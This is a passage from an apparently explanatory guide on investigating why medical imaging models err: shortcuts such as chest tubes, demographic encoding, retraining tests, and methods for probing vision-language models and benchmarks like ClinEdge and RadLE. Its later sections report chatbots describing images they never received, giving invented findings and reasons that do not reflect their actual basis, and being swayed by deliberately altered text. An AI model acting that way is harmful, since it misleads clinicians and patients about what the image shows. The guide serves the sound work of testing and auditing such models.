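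Finally, the result should agree with real cases, even if there are only a few. Pérez-García and colleagues built their test on earlier work by Rueckel and colleagues, who had found that pneumothorax models did markedly worse on real films with a tube but no pneumothorax. This agreement supports the direction of the effect. The 16 real films in the test set could also roughly indicate its size. If the classifier flagged 13 of them (an invented figure), the rate would be 81%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 96%, which would be consistent with the 82% on edited films.

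Disagreement between edited and real films is also informative, because it can help investigators find faulty edits. Suppose an investigator takes 100 films of treated pneumothoraces, removes the pneumothorax but keeps the tube, and finds that the model still flags 61. The model flags only 38 of 100 real films with a tube and a healthy lung, a gap too large to blame on chance. Radiologists then review the edited films and still see some pneumothorax on 25, of which the model had flagged 23. On the 75 clean edits, the model still raised 38 false alarms, or 51%, and the remaining 13-point difference from the real films could be chance. But the 25 failed edits may have involved the largest pneumothoraces, so the investigator should check which patients were excluded before applying the 51% to all of them.

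## Telling the cause from what merely accompanies it

A well-controlled image edit can show that a chest tube raises a model's score, but not how much of the model's error on untreated patients comes from its reliance on tubes, or how it came to rely on them. To answer those questions, an investigator has to rule out other explanations that fit the same errors.

### Five explanations for one gap

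Suppose an investigator has confirmed on new cases that a model misses more pneumothoraces in patients without a chest tube. A causal diagram helps to list what could produce this gap. Each arrow means that changing the thing on its left would change the thing on its right:

size of the pneumothorax → decision to drain it → tube on the film → score

size of the pneumothorax → visibility of the lung's edge → score

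The size of a pneumothorax is a confounder because it affects both the model's score and the doctor's decision to insert a chest tube. Doctors drain large pneumothoraces more often, so treated cases would score higher even if the model ignored tubes. Pasting a tube into an image breaks the link between the doctor's decision and the tube, because the investigator now chooses which images show one. Comparing cases of equal size leaves the causal links in place but stops size from creating a difference in scores.

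Singh recommends such diagrams in *Seeing is Not Always Believing* because they can also expose selection effects. For example, a test set might contain only films that a radiologist called abnormal. A film without a pneumothorax gets into that set only if something else is wrong, so fluid will be more common in the films without a pneumothorax than in those with one, even if the two conditions are unrelated across the whole hospital.

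The table lists five explanations for the gap and the result to expect if each were the whole explanation.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the tube | Adding a tube to the same film raises the score enough to close the gap |
| Untreated cases are harder to see | The gap disappears among cases of equal size and visibility |
| The reference labels are wrong | The gap disappears when radiologists re-read the cases with CT |
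| Training included too few untreated cases | The gap shrinks when the training set grows but the mix of cases stays the same |
| The model relies on something that accompanies the tube | Editing the companion changes the score, and editing the tube alone does not |

In the simplest case, an investigator can separate any two explanations by running the test for either one, but some pairs need more care. A patient with a chest drain may also have air under the skin or a surgical clip, so an image edit meant to test the effect of the tube must leave those unchanged. Hard cases are also more likely to be mislabeled, so the investigator should correct the labels before matching cases for difficulty. Re-reading the test cases reveals correct answers that were counted as errors because the label was wrong, but it can't show what the model learned from wrong labels during training.

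Difficult images and scarce training examples are easy to confuse as causes because both leave the model poor at recognizing the disease. If radiologists easily find the disease on films where the model misses it, scarcity becomes more plausible. Adding untreated cases to the training set wouldn't show which cause is responsible, because it would also weaken the association between the tube and the diagnosis.

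People often blame a model's errors on a shortage of training examples, but that explanation needs more checking than it gets. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that a network did worse on women, younger patients and older patients, and suggested that this reflected their share of the training data. But women made up 52.9% of the films from PadChest, the Spanish collection, and the AUC was still lower for them than for men (0.913 against 0.958). Patients over 65 made up 62.6% and had an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.966 for patients aged 40 to 64, a group half the size. Something other than group size must contribute to the differences in that collection.

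Poor results at another hospital don't show that a model relies on a shortcut either. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on Spanish X-rays and tested them on American ones. Networks trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned local quirks. But networks trained on the lungs alone did no better, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

### Recognising race from a radiograph

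Demographics are harder to investigate than tubes because nobody can erase a patient's age, sex or race from an image. Sourget and colleagues point out that anatomical confounders are hard to detect when they overlap the disease.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest radiographs from other hospitals. Radiologists had assumed this was nearly impossible. The team tested possible explanations by measuring how well other information predicted race without the image.

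| Information | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnostic labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest radiograph | above 0.95 |

A network that recognised race only through body-mass index could predict it no better than someone who knew the index itself. The same reasoning applies to the combined list if the records are accurate. It doesn't rule out unrecorded factors, and Gichoya and colleagues could not say what the networks had recognised. A ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole for predicting race, so the information wasn't in one place. Networks trained on films from a single hospital or machine still predicted race, so differences between sites can't fully explain the predictions.

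Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used ultrasound videos of the heart and reached a different conclusion. A network trained at Stanford predicted race in patients from a Los Angeles hospital with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71. Predicting race from the patients' other diagnoses alone gave an AUC of 0.62.

They then changed the training data. With equal shares of men among white and non-white patients, the AUC for race was 0.57. As they made the white group increasingly male and the non-white group increasingly female, the AUC for race rose towards the network's AUC for sex, about 0.84. Imbalances in age had a similar effect. When they instead varied the racial mix and predicted sex or age, the results changed little.

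This shows convincingly that a network can predict race by recognising something else. However, a network that recognised only sex could only guess race in a balanced test set, so the test videos must have had the same imbalance as the training videos. To find out what such a network has learned, an investigator should test every version on the same balanced set.

The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Low-resolution videos of the heart may contain less information about race than a chest radiograph, and Duffy and colleagues say that they can't extend their findings to other kinds of image. Their explanation would account for the chest results only if some unrecorded confounder predicted race far better than all the recorded ones together. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity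 from the values of vital signs alone.

### Encoding a fact and using it

A network encodes a patient's race if someone can recover it from the internal numbers h₁ to hₙ. It uses race for a diagnosis only if that information affects the score. Suppose a network produces just two numbers, h₁, which rises with fluid around the lung, and h₂, which differs between racial groups. If the output for fluid is

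z = 4h₁ + 0h₂ − 2,

the network encodes race and makes no use of it.

To test for encoding, researchers freeze a trained network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict race. Earlier work had treated success as a sign that the diagnosis relied on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed why that doesn't follow. They ran the test on four networks, with these AUCs on CheXpert:

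| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for diagnosis on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained for diagnosis on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed a radiograph, so it can't have learned to diagnose by race, yet it did as well as the others. A new last layer can use any information in a network's vectors, including information that the original last layer didn't use. The same caution applies to *SHORTKIT-ML*, the 2026 software that looks for shortcuts in those vectors. Researchers still have to test whether what it finds affects the network's output.

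With access to the internal numbers, an investigator can try a more direct test of use. If the new layer's weights form the vector v, the investigator removes that direction from each image's vector,

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v,

and calculates the diagnosis from h′. A score that barely changes suggests that the network makes little use of this direction. The test can mislead both ways, since other directions may also carry information about race, and v may carry some about the disease. With only black-box access, the nearest equivalent is a generated image with the patient's apparent sex or age changed, subject to all the checks that such edits need.

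### When the test patients create the gap

An investigator can also compare errors between groups, but the groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Suppose that a model wrongly clears 30% of ill patients under 50 and 15% of older ones, whatever their race (the figures are invented). If half of the ill Black patients and a fifth of the ill white patients are under 50, the model wrongly clears 22.5% of the ill Black patients and 18% of the ill white patients. The gap disappears if both groups have the same mix of ages.

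Glocker and colleagues made this kind of correction by resampling, which means drawing films repeatedly from the test set until the racial groups match in size, age and how common disease is. Resampling requires no training data. They had set the model's operating point to wrongly clear 20% of patients overall. On CheXpert, the rate for Black patients was about 3 percentage points higher, and resampling removed the difference. They also swapped training sets between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, and found much the same gaps. If an association peculiar to one training set had caused the gaps, the swap should have changed them.

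Even after resampling, the model remained worse at detecting fluid around the lung in Black patients on CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that race itself affected the diagnosis, and they mention label errors as a possible cause that resampling can't correct. They acknowledge that plots of the network's internal numbers, which they partly relied on to look for such evidence, can miss weak effects.

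Although age explains the gap in the invented example, the model still sends home more Black patients who are ill. The explanation changes what a hospital should repair, which in this case is the model's performance on younger people.

### Whether stronger encoding means larger gaps

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a new last layer could predict the attribute and how much error rates differed between groups.

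The networks that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise films without disease, 0.71 for race when it was to detect fluid, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models use demographics as shortcuts. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports that the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, said nobody had made this link before.

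The correlation is suggestive, but a training setting could change both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. Age is especially difficult because older patients have more disease, so a network that learns more about disease will tend to encode age too. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained some networks to discard demographic information, and on average these had the smallest gaps on films from other hospitals. This is closer to an experiment, although such training may also remove other information.

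Some gaps between groups in the study appeared only when a model was used at a different hospital. One network, trained at Stanford to recognise films without disease, wrongly cleared ill men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. An investigator in Boston could easily blame a shortcut based on sex, but the immediate cause was that the change of hospital affected women more.

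The disagreement with Glocker's team is partly about which attribute to study. Yang's strongest correlations include age, and Glocker's plots also showed younger patients' films clustering with the healthy ones. The evidence that the model uses an attribute is weakest for race.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues, contrary to a common reading of all this work, that encoding a patient's demographic group isn't in itself unfair and can sometimes help, for instance by keeping a model from inheriting biases in how people define disease. To prevent demographic shortcuts, it suggests methods such as one by Brown and colleagues instead of forcing a network to discard demographic information.

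### Beer, beans and knee radiographs

In *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling warned against stopping at the first explanation. They trained networks on knee radiographs from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although there is no plausible reason for a knee to show whether someone eats beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the networks also produced heat maps, which were as spurious as the predictions.

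An abstract by the same group suggests how the predictions were possible. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a network could identify the clinical centre that took a radiograph with over 95% accuracy, and that patients differed considerably between centres. If diet differed too, the diagram would be:

centre → equipment and markers → look of the image

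centre → local diet → avoiding beer

Suppose two centres each supply 100 patients, and 60 patients at the first and 20 at the second avoid beer (invented figures). A network that recognised only the centre would score every patient at the first centre higher than every patient at the second. It would reach an AUC of 0.71 for predicting who avoids beer without any information about individual patients.

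According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, attempts to remove such influences were only marginally successful. Hill explained that a model prevented from learning one influence would learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year a radiograph was taken.

This happens because a centre leaves many traces in its images. If the network has been recognising the centre by its marker, covering the markers still leaves the brightness, the sharpness and the position of the knee. Further training then makes the network rely more on these, because they still help to predict the answer. Some of the remaining information may also be anatomical. Men drink more beer than women on average, and a network may recognise sex from the knee, so equipment may not explain all of the 0.73.

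As with the cropped COVID-19 radiographs, retraining without the marker can't show whether the first network relied on it. A more dangerous mistake is to stop investigating once an edit has confirmed that the first network responds to markers and the developer has removed them. After confirming one feature, the investigator should work out how much of the original gap it accounts for and keep looking if much remains unexplained.

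Testing the centre itself, one step back in the diagram, is often more efficient than testing each trace it leaves. If a network relied only on recognising the centre, its AUC on images from a single centre would be about 0.5, no better than guessing. This one test covers markers, brightness and everything else that the centre's images have in common. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, something about the patients, or about how the centre's practice varied, must also contribute.

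### Changing the training data to test the cause

Once an investigator has shown that a model depends on a feature, the next step is to find out whether an association in the training data caused the dependence, starting by counting how often the feature appears with and without the diagnosis. If the training set is too large to label completely, a random sample of 200 films with a pneumothorax and 200 without is a good start. Finding tubes on 140 of the films with a pneumothorax (70%) and 10 of those without (5%) would establish a strong association, with confidence intervals of only a few points either side. The sample must come from the films the developer used for training, after any exclusions.

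The count shows what the model could have learned. To find out whether the association was enough to make the model depend on the tube, the developer changes the association in the training data, retrains the same kind of network on each version of the data, and tests all the networks on the same films. The table gives invented results for adding a tube to 100 films of untreated pneumothoraces, with five networks trained on each version.

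| Tubes in the training films | Change in number detected |
|---|---|
| As found: 70% with pneumothorax, 5% without | +14 to +20 |
| Removed: no films with tubes | −3 to +8 |
| Balanced: 20% in both groups | −2 to +3 |
| Reversed: 5% with pneumothorax, 70% without | −22 to −15 |

Removing the films with tubes from the training set gives the least clear result, because a network trained without tubes may respond to one unpredictably. Balancing keeps tubes in the training set but makes them useless for predicting the diagnosis. Reversing the association between tubes and the diagnosis is the most demanding test. Small pneumothoraces or faulty labels might explain why a tube's effect shrinks, but not why a tube would start lowering the score.

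All versions of the training set need the same number of films and the same share with a pneumothorax. Healthy lungs with tubes are rare, so the reversed set may have to be small, and the developer must then cut the others to the same size. Otherwise a network could do worse because it had less to learn from. Each version also needs repeated training runs, because two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points can differ by several cases. Intermediate versions, like the graded imbalances that Duffy and colleagues used, can show whether the network depends more on tubes as their association with pneumothorax grows stronger.

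The developer should start from the same pre-trained network as the original product. If the tube still has an effect after balancing, that effect may come from the pre-training. A positive result in the retrained networks shows that this association can cause this kind of network to rely on tubes. The association is therefore the probable source of the original model's reliance on them, though perhaps not the only one.

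### How labels and practice create the association

The last link is the practice that put the association into the data. In large public collections, labelling is an obvious candidate. Rafferty and colleagues show a report in which the request was to "evaluate for pneumonia" and the conclusion was that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the film as pneumonia.

Two radiologists judged the labels of 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each set covered six labels, with 20 films per label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the labels.

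| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| All six labels | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The sample gave rare and common labels equal weight, so the bottom row does not measure the overall accuracy of either collection. When each label is weighted by how common it was among the MIMIC-CXR films the team used, agreement rises to about 69% and 73%. Some of the remaining disagreement is between readers, since the two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the films. A radiologist with a single image may also miss a pneumothorax that the original reader could check against earlier films. But when the team checked the reports for the disputed CheXpert films, the report supported a radiologist against the label in 64 of 70 cases, so the software had evidently misread many of those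 reports.

An investigator needs to know whether label errors are more common with or without the suspected feature. Suppose that 1,000 films are labelled pneumothorax, 700 with a tube and 300 without, and that careful re-reading confirms 630 of the first group and 150 of the second (invented figures). Half of the films without a tube, which serve as the model's examples of untreated pneumothorax, don't show one. Correcting the labels would fix that problem, but it would also raise the share with a tube from 70% to 81%, making the model more likely to rely on the tube as a shortcut. To separate the two effects, the developer should retrain once with corrected labels alone and once with tube frequency balanced as well.

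If repeat imaging after treatment produced the association, tubes should be much rarer on each patient's first film than on later ones. If they are equally common, patients may have arrived from other hospitals with tubes already in place. The radiographers and the people who assembled the archive can often say which explanation is right, and investigators can use their account to decide what else to count.

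Combining collections can also lead a model to rely on where a film came from. Rafferty and colleagues trained a network to tell which of four public collections a film came from, and it was almost always right. In the films they used, pneumothorax made up about 10% of the labels in CheXpert and 0.2% in PadChest. A model trained on both could lower its pneumothorax scores for any film that looked like it came from PadChest and be right nearly every time.

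### What is possible without the training data

A hospital investigating a commercial product usually can't count cases in the training data or retrain the model. It can still show that the model's score depends on a particular feature by comparing matched patients and editing images, and it can resample its own test cases to check whether a gap between groups comes from the mix of patients. It can also rule out a shortcut as the cause of an error. If adding and removing tubes doesn't change the score in films like the one the product misread, reliance on tubes did not cause that error, whatever the training data contained.

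The hospital can't show that an association in the training data taught the product to rely on tubes. Training a similar network on public films would show that this explanation is possible, and the case would be stronger if the vendor confirmed that it used those films. Even then, the vendor may have excluded follow-up images or corrected the labels. It is also hard for the hospital to tell whether the training data had too few examples of the missed findings. If radiologists find them easily, though, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the product misses them.

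A defensible finding might read: "Adding a chest tube raises this product's pneumothorax score, and this accounts for about half of the difference in sensitivity between treated and untreated patients at our hospital. We have not established why the product responds to tubes." The hospital can then ask the vendor how many training films showed a tube, with and without a pneumothorax, how many came from each hospital, and who or what labelled them.

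## Investigating models that read images and answer in text

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Some are general-purpose chatbots, and patients and doctors can upload a radiograph to one and ask what it shows. An investigator can test such a model with the same matched patients and edited films used to test an image classifier, but the model also responds to the wording of the question, the patient's history and any words printed on the film. Unlike a classifier, it usually gives no score, its answer can change from one run to the next, and it often gives a reason for its answer.

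### How the model produces an answer

In most designs, an image encoder turns the radiograph into a series of vectors, and a further layer converts these into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words (tokens). The language model processes the image and the text together and generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a number zᵢ for every possible token i and picks one at random with probability

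pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, controls how often it picks a less likely token. Suppose that the only possible answers are "yes", with z = 1, and "no", with z = 2. At T = 1 the model answers "yes" in 27% of runs, and at T = 0.2 in fewer than 1%. Chatbots usually hide this setting, so an investigator who has one wrong answer can't tell whether the model nearly always gives it or gives it one time in four. The share of repeated runs that report a disease is the closest substitute for a classifier's score.

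Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the image affects the answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes an explanation of how training can produce a model that largely ignores the image. The language part has already learned from a lot of text, so it starts out good at predicting answers from questions, which leaves the image part little to learn. People also tend to ask about an image because it shows something, so a model that fills in a missing image from the question will lean towards abnormal findings.

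### Answers that don't need the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models described images they had never received and reasoned about them in detail, with a bias towards disease. The models also scored strikingly well on medical image questions without any images. When told to guess without an image, they scored much lower.

A high score on a set of image questions is weak evidence that a model reads images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a medical model only the text of questions about chest radiographs. It answered 55.3% correctly, more than two systems that process both images and text. It scored 91.8% on questions about findings that were all present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that at least one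 of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions across ten subject areas. Because it pools the five models, that figure overstates what any one of them can do. More usefully, the paper reports that adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area, so an investigator can't assume that a model which uses photographs of skin also uses radiographs.

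*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) tests for this problem with questions about pairs of images. The pairs were selected from a public radiology collection because one medical encoder represented the two images almost identically, although a general-purpose vision model clearly distinguished them. GPT-4 used the captions to write one question per pair, with opposite correct answers for the two images, and a radiologist checked and revised the questions. A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs and giving the same answer for both images would never succeed.

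Of 13 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than guessing, with 29.5%. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, got about half of the single answers right, which looks like guessing, but at most 1.1% of the pairs, because it gave the same answer to both images more than 95% of the time. Sepehri and colleagues chose the pairs because they were hard to tell apart, so these figures don't show how often models confuse ordinary radiographs. The models are now old, but the scoring rule remains useful because a model can't pass by favoring the more common answer.

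### Words on the film and in the request

An image classifier has to learn in training that a particular printed mark goes with a disease, but a vision-language model can read "84 F ICU" and connect it with anything it has learned from text about elderly women in intensive care. Its response to burnt-in text may therefore have nothing to do with any collection of radiographs, so counting marks in the imaging data may not reveal its source.

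One image in *MediConfusion* had the correct answer written on it. The five commercial models and two of the open general-purpose models consistently answered correctly for that image, but none of the medical models did. Sepehri and colleagues suggest that the medical models couldn't read the text. That is likely, but the evidence is only one image, and the obvious test is to erase the words and ask the models again.

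Investigators can look for such text before they start. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes an audit of medical image questions for visible text, treatment devices and clues about the patient's social background. To find text, the audit uses a model instructed to transcribe only what appears in the pixels, including labels, arrows and scanner overlays, and to infer nothing from the question or the file name. The model doesn't judge at this stage whether the text gives the answer away.

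Text can also mislead these models. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows examples where deliberately altered text led several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to misdiagnose images such as mammograms and CT scans. This can happen without any intent to harm, because referral notes often contain a wrong guess. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the clinical history, the wording of the request, and how well the text matched the image. The text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence, irrelevant history influenced the answers, and requests with the same meaning produced different answers.

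### Why a stated reason is not evidence of the cause

When a model answers "no pneumothorax, because the lung markings reach the chest wall", it generates the reason by the same process as the answer, so the reason may not explain why it gave that answer. If the reason comes after the answer, the model has generated text that fits the answer it already gave. If the reason comes first, it may influence the answer, but it can still describe something that isn't on the film. The models in Asadi's study gave detailed reasons for findings on images that didn't exist.

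*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because the output alone does not show whether the model ignored it. Matching answers do not prove that the model ignored the image. If the patient's history already points to the right diagnosis, a model that examined the image carefully would give the same answer as one that never received it. The comparison is most informative when the image and the text point to different diagnoses.

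A model's stated reason is still a useful hypothesis, because it often includes a specific feature and location. Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax and cites a thin white line at the top of the left lung. The investigator can erase the line in one copy of the image, make a control edit nearby in another, and run the model several times on each. If the model still reports the pneumothorax and cites the line after it has been erased, the line did not produce the answer. If the model stops reporting the pneumothorax only when the line is erased, the stated reason was at least partly right.

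### Changing one input at a time

Each test below changes a single input and compares repeated runs before and after the change.

| Change | Expected if the model uses the image properly | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | The model answers that it has no image and doesn't describe one | Announcing that the image is missing changes the question as well |
| Substitute another patient's image | The findings change to match the new image | The new image may differ in view or quality as well as disease |
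| Reverse the history | The findings stay the same | The most likely diagnosis may properly change |
| Alter the printed age or sex | The findings stay the same | The new text may contradict the anatomy or the written request |
| Reword the question | The findings and the diagnosis stay the same | The new wording may ask for something slightly different |
| Repeat the run | The findings stay the same nearly every time | Earlier answers in the same conversation, or a software update, may influence later ones |

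The investigator should ask the model for its findings and its diagnosis separately, because a patient's history can properly change the diagnosis but not the findings. For example, a shadow in the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a fever and more likely to be cancer if the patient is a heavy smoker who has lost weight, but the shadow's position and size are the same in either case.

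To test the effect of removing an image, the investigator leaves the request unchanged, because Asadi's results show that models behave differently when told to guess than when the request assumes an image is present. Some products require a file with every request. In that case the investigator has to upload a blank image and should record having done so, because a model may respond differently to a black rectangle than to no image.

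A good substitute is as similar as possible to the original except for the disease. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a training method that pairs each image with one that has a different label but that software rates as similar. The same rule suits this test. If the original shows a pneumothorax, an image of a healthy chest is a better substitute than one of a healthy knee, because almost any model would notice the change from a chest to a knee.

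When the investigator changes a printed age from 84 to 34, the written request should leave out the age so that the two don't conflict. The control edits for burnt-in text apply here too. The investigator can also leave the film unedited and type "34-year-old" into the request, which isn't possible with a classifier. If the typed and printed words have the same effect, the model is probably responding to their meaning rather than to an altered patch of the image.

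### One case with repeated runs

Suppose a chatbot received a radiograph with a small left-sided pneumothorax, confirmed by CT, and a note reading "three days of fever and cough". It reported pneumonia and no pneumothorax, explaining that the lung markings reached the chest wall on both sides. The investigator suspects that the note caused the error and decides in advance to combine three histories with three image conditions: the original film, a similar film of a healthy chest, and no film. Each combination gets 20 runs, each in a new conversation. The table shows how many of the 20 answers reported a pneumothorax (all figures are invented).

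| History | Film with pneumothorax | Healthy film | No film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Sudden chest pain after a lung biopsy | 19 | 13 | 14 |

The first column suggests that the note about fever and cough caused most of the misses on this film. Deleting the note raises the number of correct answers from 4 to 15, a difference that chance would produce about once in 800 such experiments (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.001). The model still missed the pneumothorax in 5 of 20 runs without any history, possibly because the pneumothorax is small.

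The biopsy history did not fix the problem, even though 19 of 20 answers in the first column were right. With that history, the model also reported a pneumothorax in 13 runs on a healthy chest and in 14 runs with no film, which an investigator who ran only the first column would miss. Without a history, the film made a difference of 14 runs (15 against 1), so the model can detect this pneumothorax. With either history, the difference was only 4 to 6 runs.

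The answers without a film can also be used to check the model's stated reason. If the model still states that the lung markings reach the chest wall in 12 of the 20 runs with the fever history and no film, that statement is associated with the history and is not evidence of what the model detected in the image.

The original input gave 4 reports in 20 runs. The investigator then changes the printed age from 84 to 34, which gives 5 in 20, and rewords "What does this radiograph show?" as "What are the findings on this film?", which gives 6. A count of 4 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, so neither change had a detectable effect, though either could have had a small one.

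All 180 runs in the table used one patient's history or film, or a stand-in for them, so they explain this error but don't show how often it happens to other patients. Measuring that frequency requires many patients with a few runs each, and the investigator has to count patients, not runs, when calculating the uncertainty. Running the versions in random order over a short period is also best, so that if the vendor updates the model partway through, the update affects every version equally.

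### ClinEdge

The most recent large collection of such failures comes from *ClinEdge*, a benchmark published in October 2026. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) assembled 32 difficult real cases, mostly orthopaedic, each with a feature that experienced doctors expected would make a superficial reading wrong. They submitted every case once to seven products through the public websites: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 results against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Eleven cases were multiple-choice, and a model that picked the right answer still failed if it misread the image.

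The products passed 47 of the 224 evaluations (21%). Perplexity failed to complete four runs for technical reasons, and these apparently count as failures, but excluding them barely changes the pass rate. The best product passed 8 of 32 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and they often made the same mistake, so a second chatbot is a poor check on the first. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the failure rates as everyday error rates, because they chose the cases for their difficulty. No physicians took the same test.

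From the graders' notes they compiled 18 failure modes in five families.

| Family | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | 5 | The model reports one fracture and misses a second |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 6 | It recommends surgery where the patient doesn't need it |
| Combining the image with the history | 2 | It follows a history that conflicts with the image |
| Consistency | 4 | It gives a different diagnosis on another day |
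| Question format | 1 | It passes with a list of options and fails without one, or the reverse |

The evidence that these products follow a conflicting history comes from one case, in which the team wrote a history to contradict the film. All seven products chose the correct option, so counting only final answers would have given a perfect score, but three failed for misinterpreting the image. The graders concluded that these three either let the false history shape their reading of the film or stopped reading it independently. That may be right, but each product received the film only with the false history. The same three might have misread it with a true history or none, as the chatbot in the invented case did in a quarter of its runs. Sending the film again without the history would show how much of the misreading the history caused.

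A similar problem affects the result on question format. Six cases appeared both with and without a list of options, and in 16 of 42 comparisons (38%) a product passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real because the confidence interval excludes zero. But some verdicts would change between two identical runs, and their notes record products that gave different answers to the same case on different dates. One run of each version isn't enough to separate the effect of the format from ordinary variation. In one of the 16 comparisons, DeepSeek failed the version with options and stated that it had not received the CT scan. A failed upload, rather than the format, would explain that result.

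Repeated runs would show whether the format explains the difference. If a product passed one version in 9 of 10 runs and the other in 2 of 10, the format would be a convincing explanation. Sharma and colleagues plan to add repeated runs and a comparison with physicians.

### Radiology's Last Exam

An earlier benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), did include repeated runs. Two radiologists chose 50 difficult cases (13 radiographs, 24 CT scans and 13 MRI scans), each with one image and one unambiguous diagnosis. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models gave a single diagnosis for each case without seeing the patient's history. An exact answer scored 1 and a partly correct one scored 0.5. Three people ran each model separately in August 2025. The last column shows how well each model's scores agreed between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement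 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Reader | Accuracy | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | |
| Trainees | 45% | |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 0.61 |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | −0.01 |

Newer models have since replaced all five, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer raised its accuracy only from 25% to 26%, while the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66.

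The agreement figures need care. Datta and colleagues describe the repeatability of Claude Opus 4.1 as poor, but a model that is almost always wrong can hardly get any other value. Kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two runs each get one case of the 50 right, but not the same one. Their scores agree on 48 cases, so pₒ = 0.96. Chance alone would give pₑ = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608, and κ comes out at −0.02. The scores also hide the opposite problem, because two different wrong diagnoses both score zero and count as agreement. For an investigation it is better to compare the answers themselves.

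Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning traces, the text these models generate before the final answer, and sorted the errors into types. In a perceptual error, the model misses a visible finding, reports one that isn't there, or puts one in the wrong place. In an interpretive error, it links a finding to the wrong disease or settles on a diagnosis too early. In a communication error, its conclusion contradicts its findings. For example, GPT-5 listed signs of overinflated lungs on a chest radiograph and then called the radiograph normal. The taxonomy also includes four biases that may contribute to these errors, with names from research on human doctors: anchoring on a first idea, favouring familiar diagnoses, neglecting part of the image, and being swayed by how the request is framed.

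### Whether an error label identifies a cause

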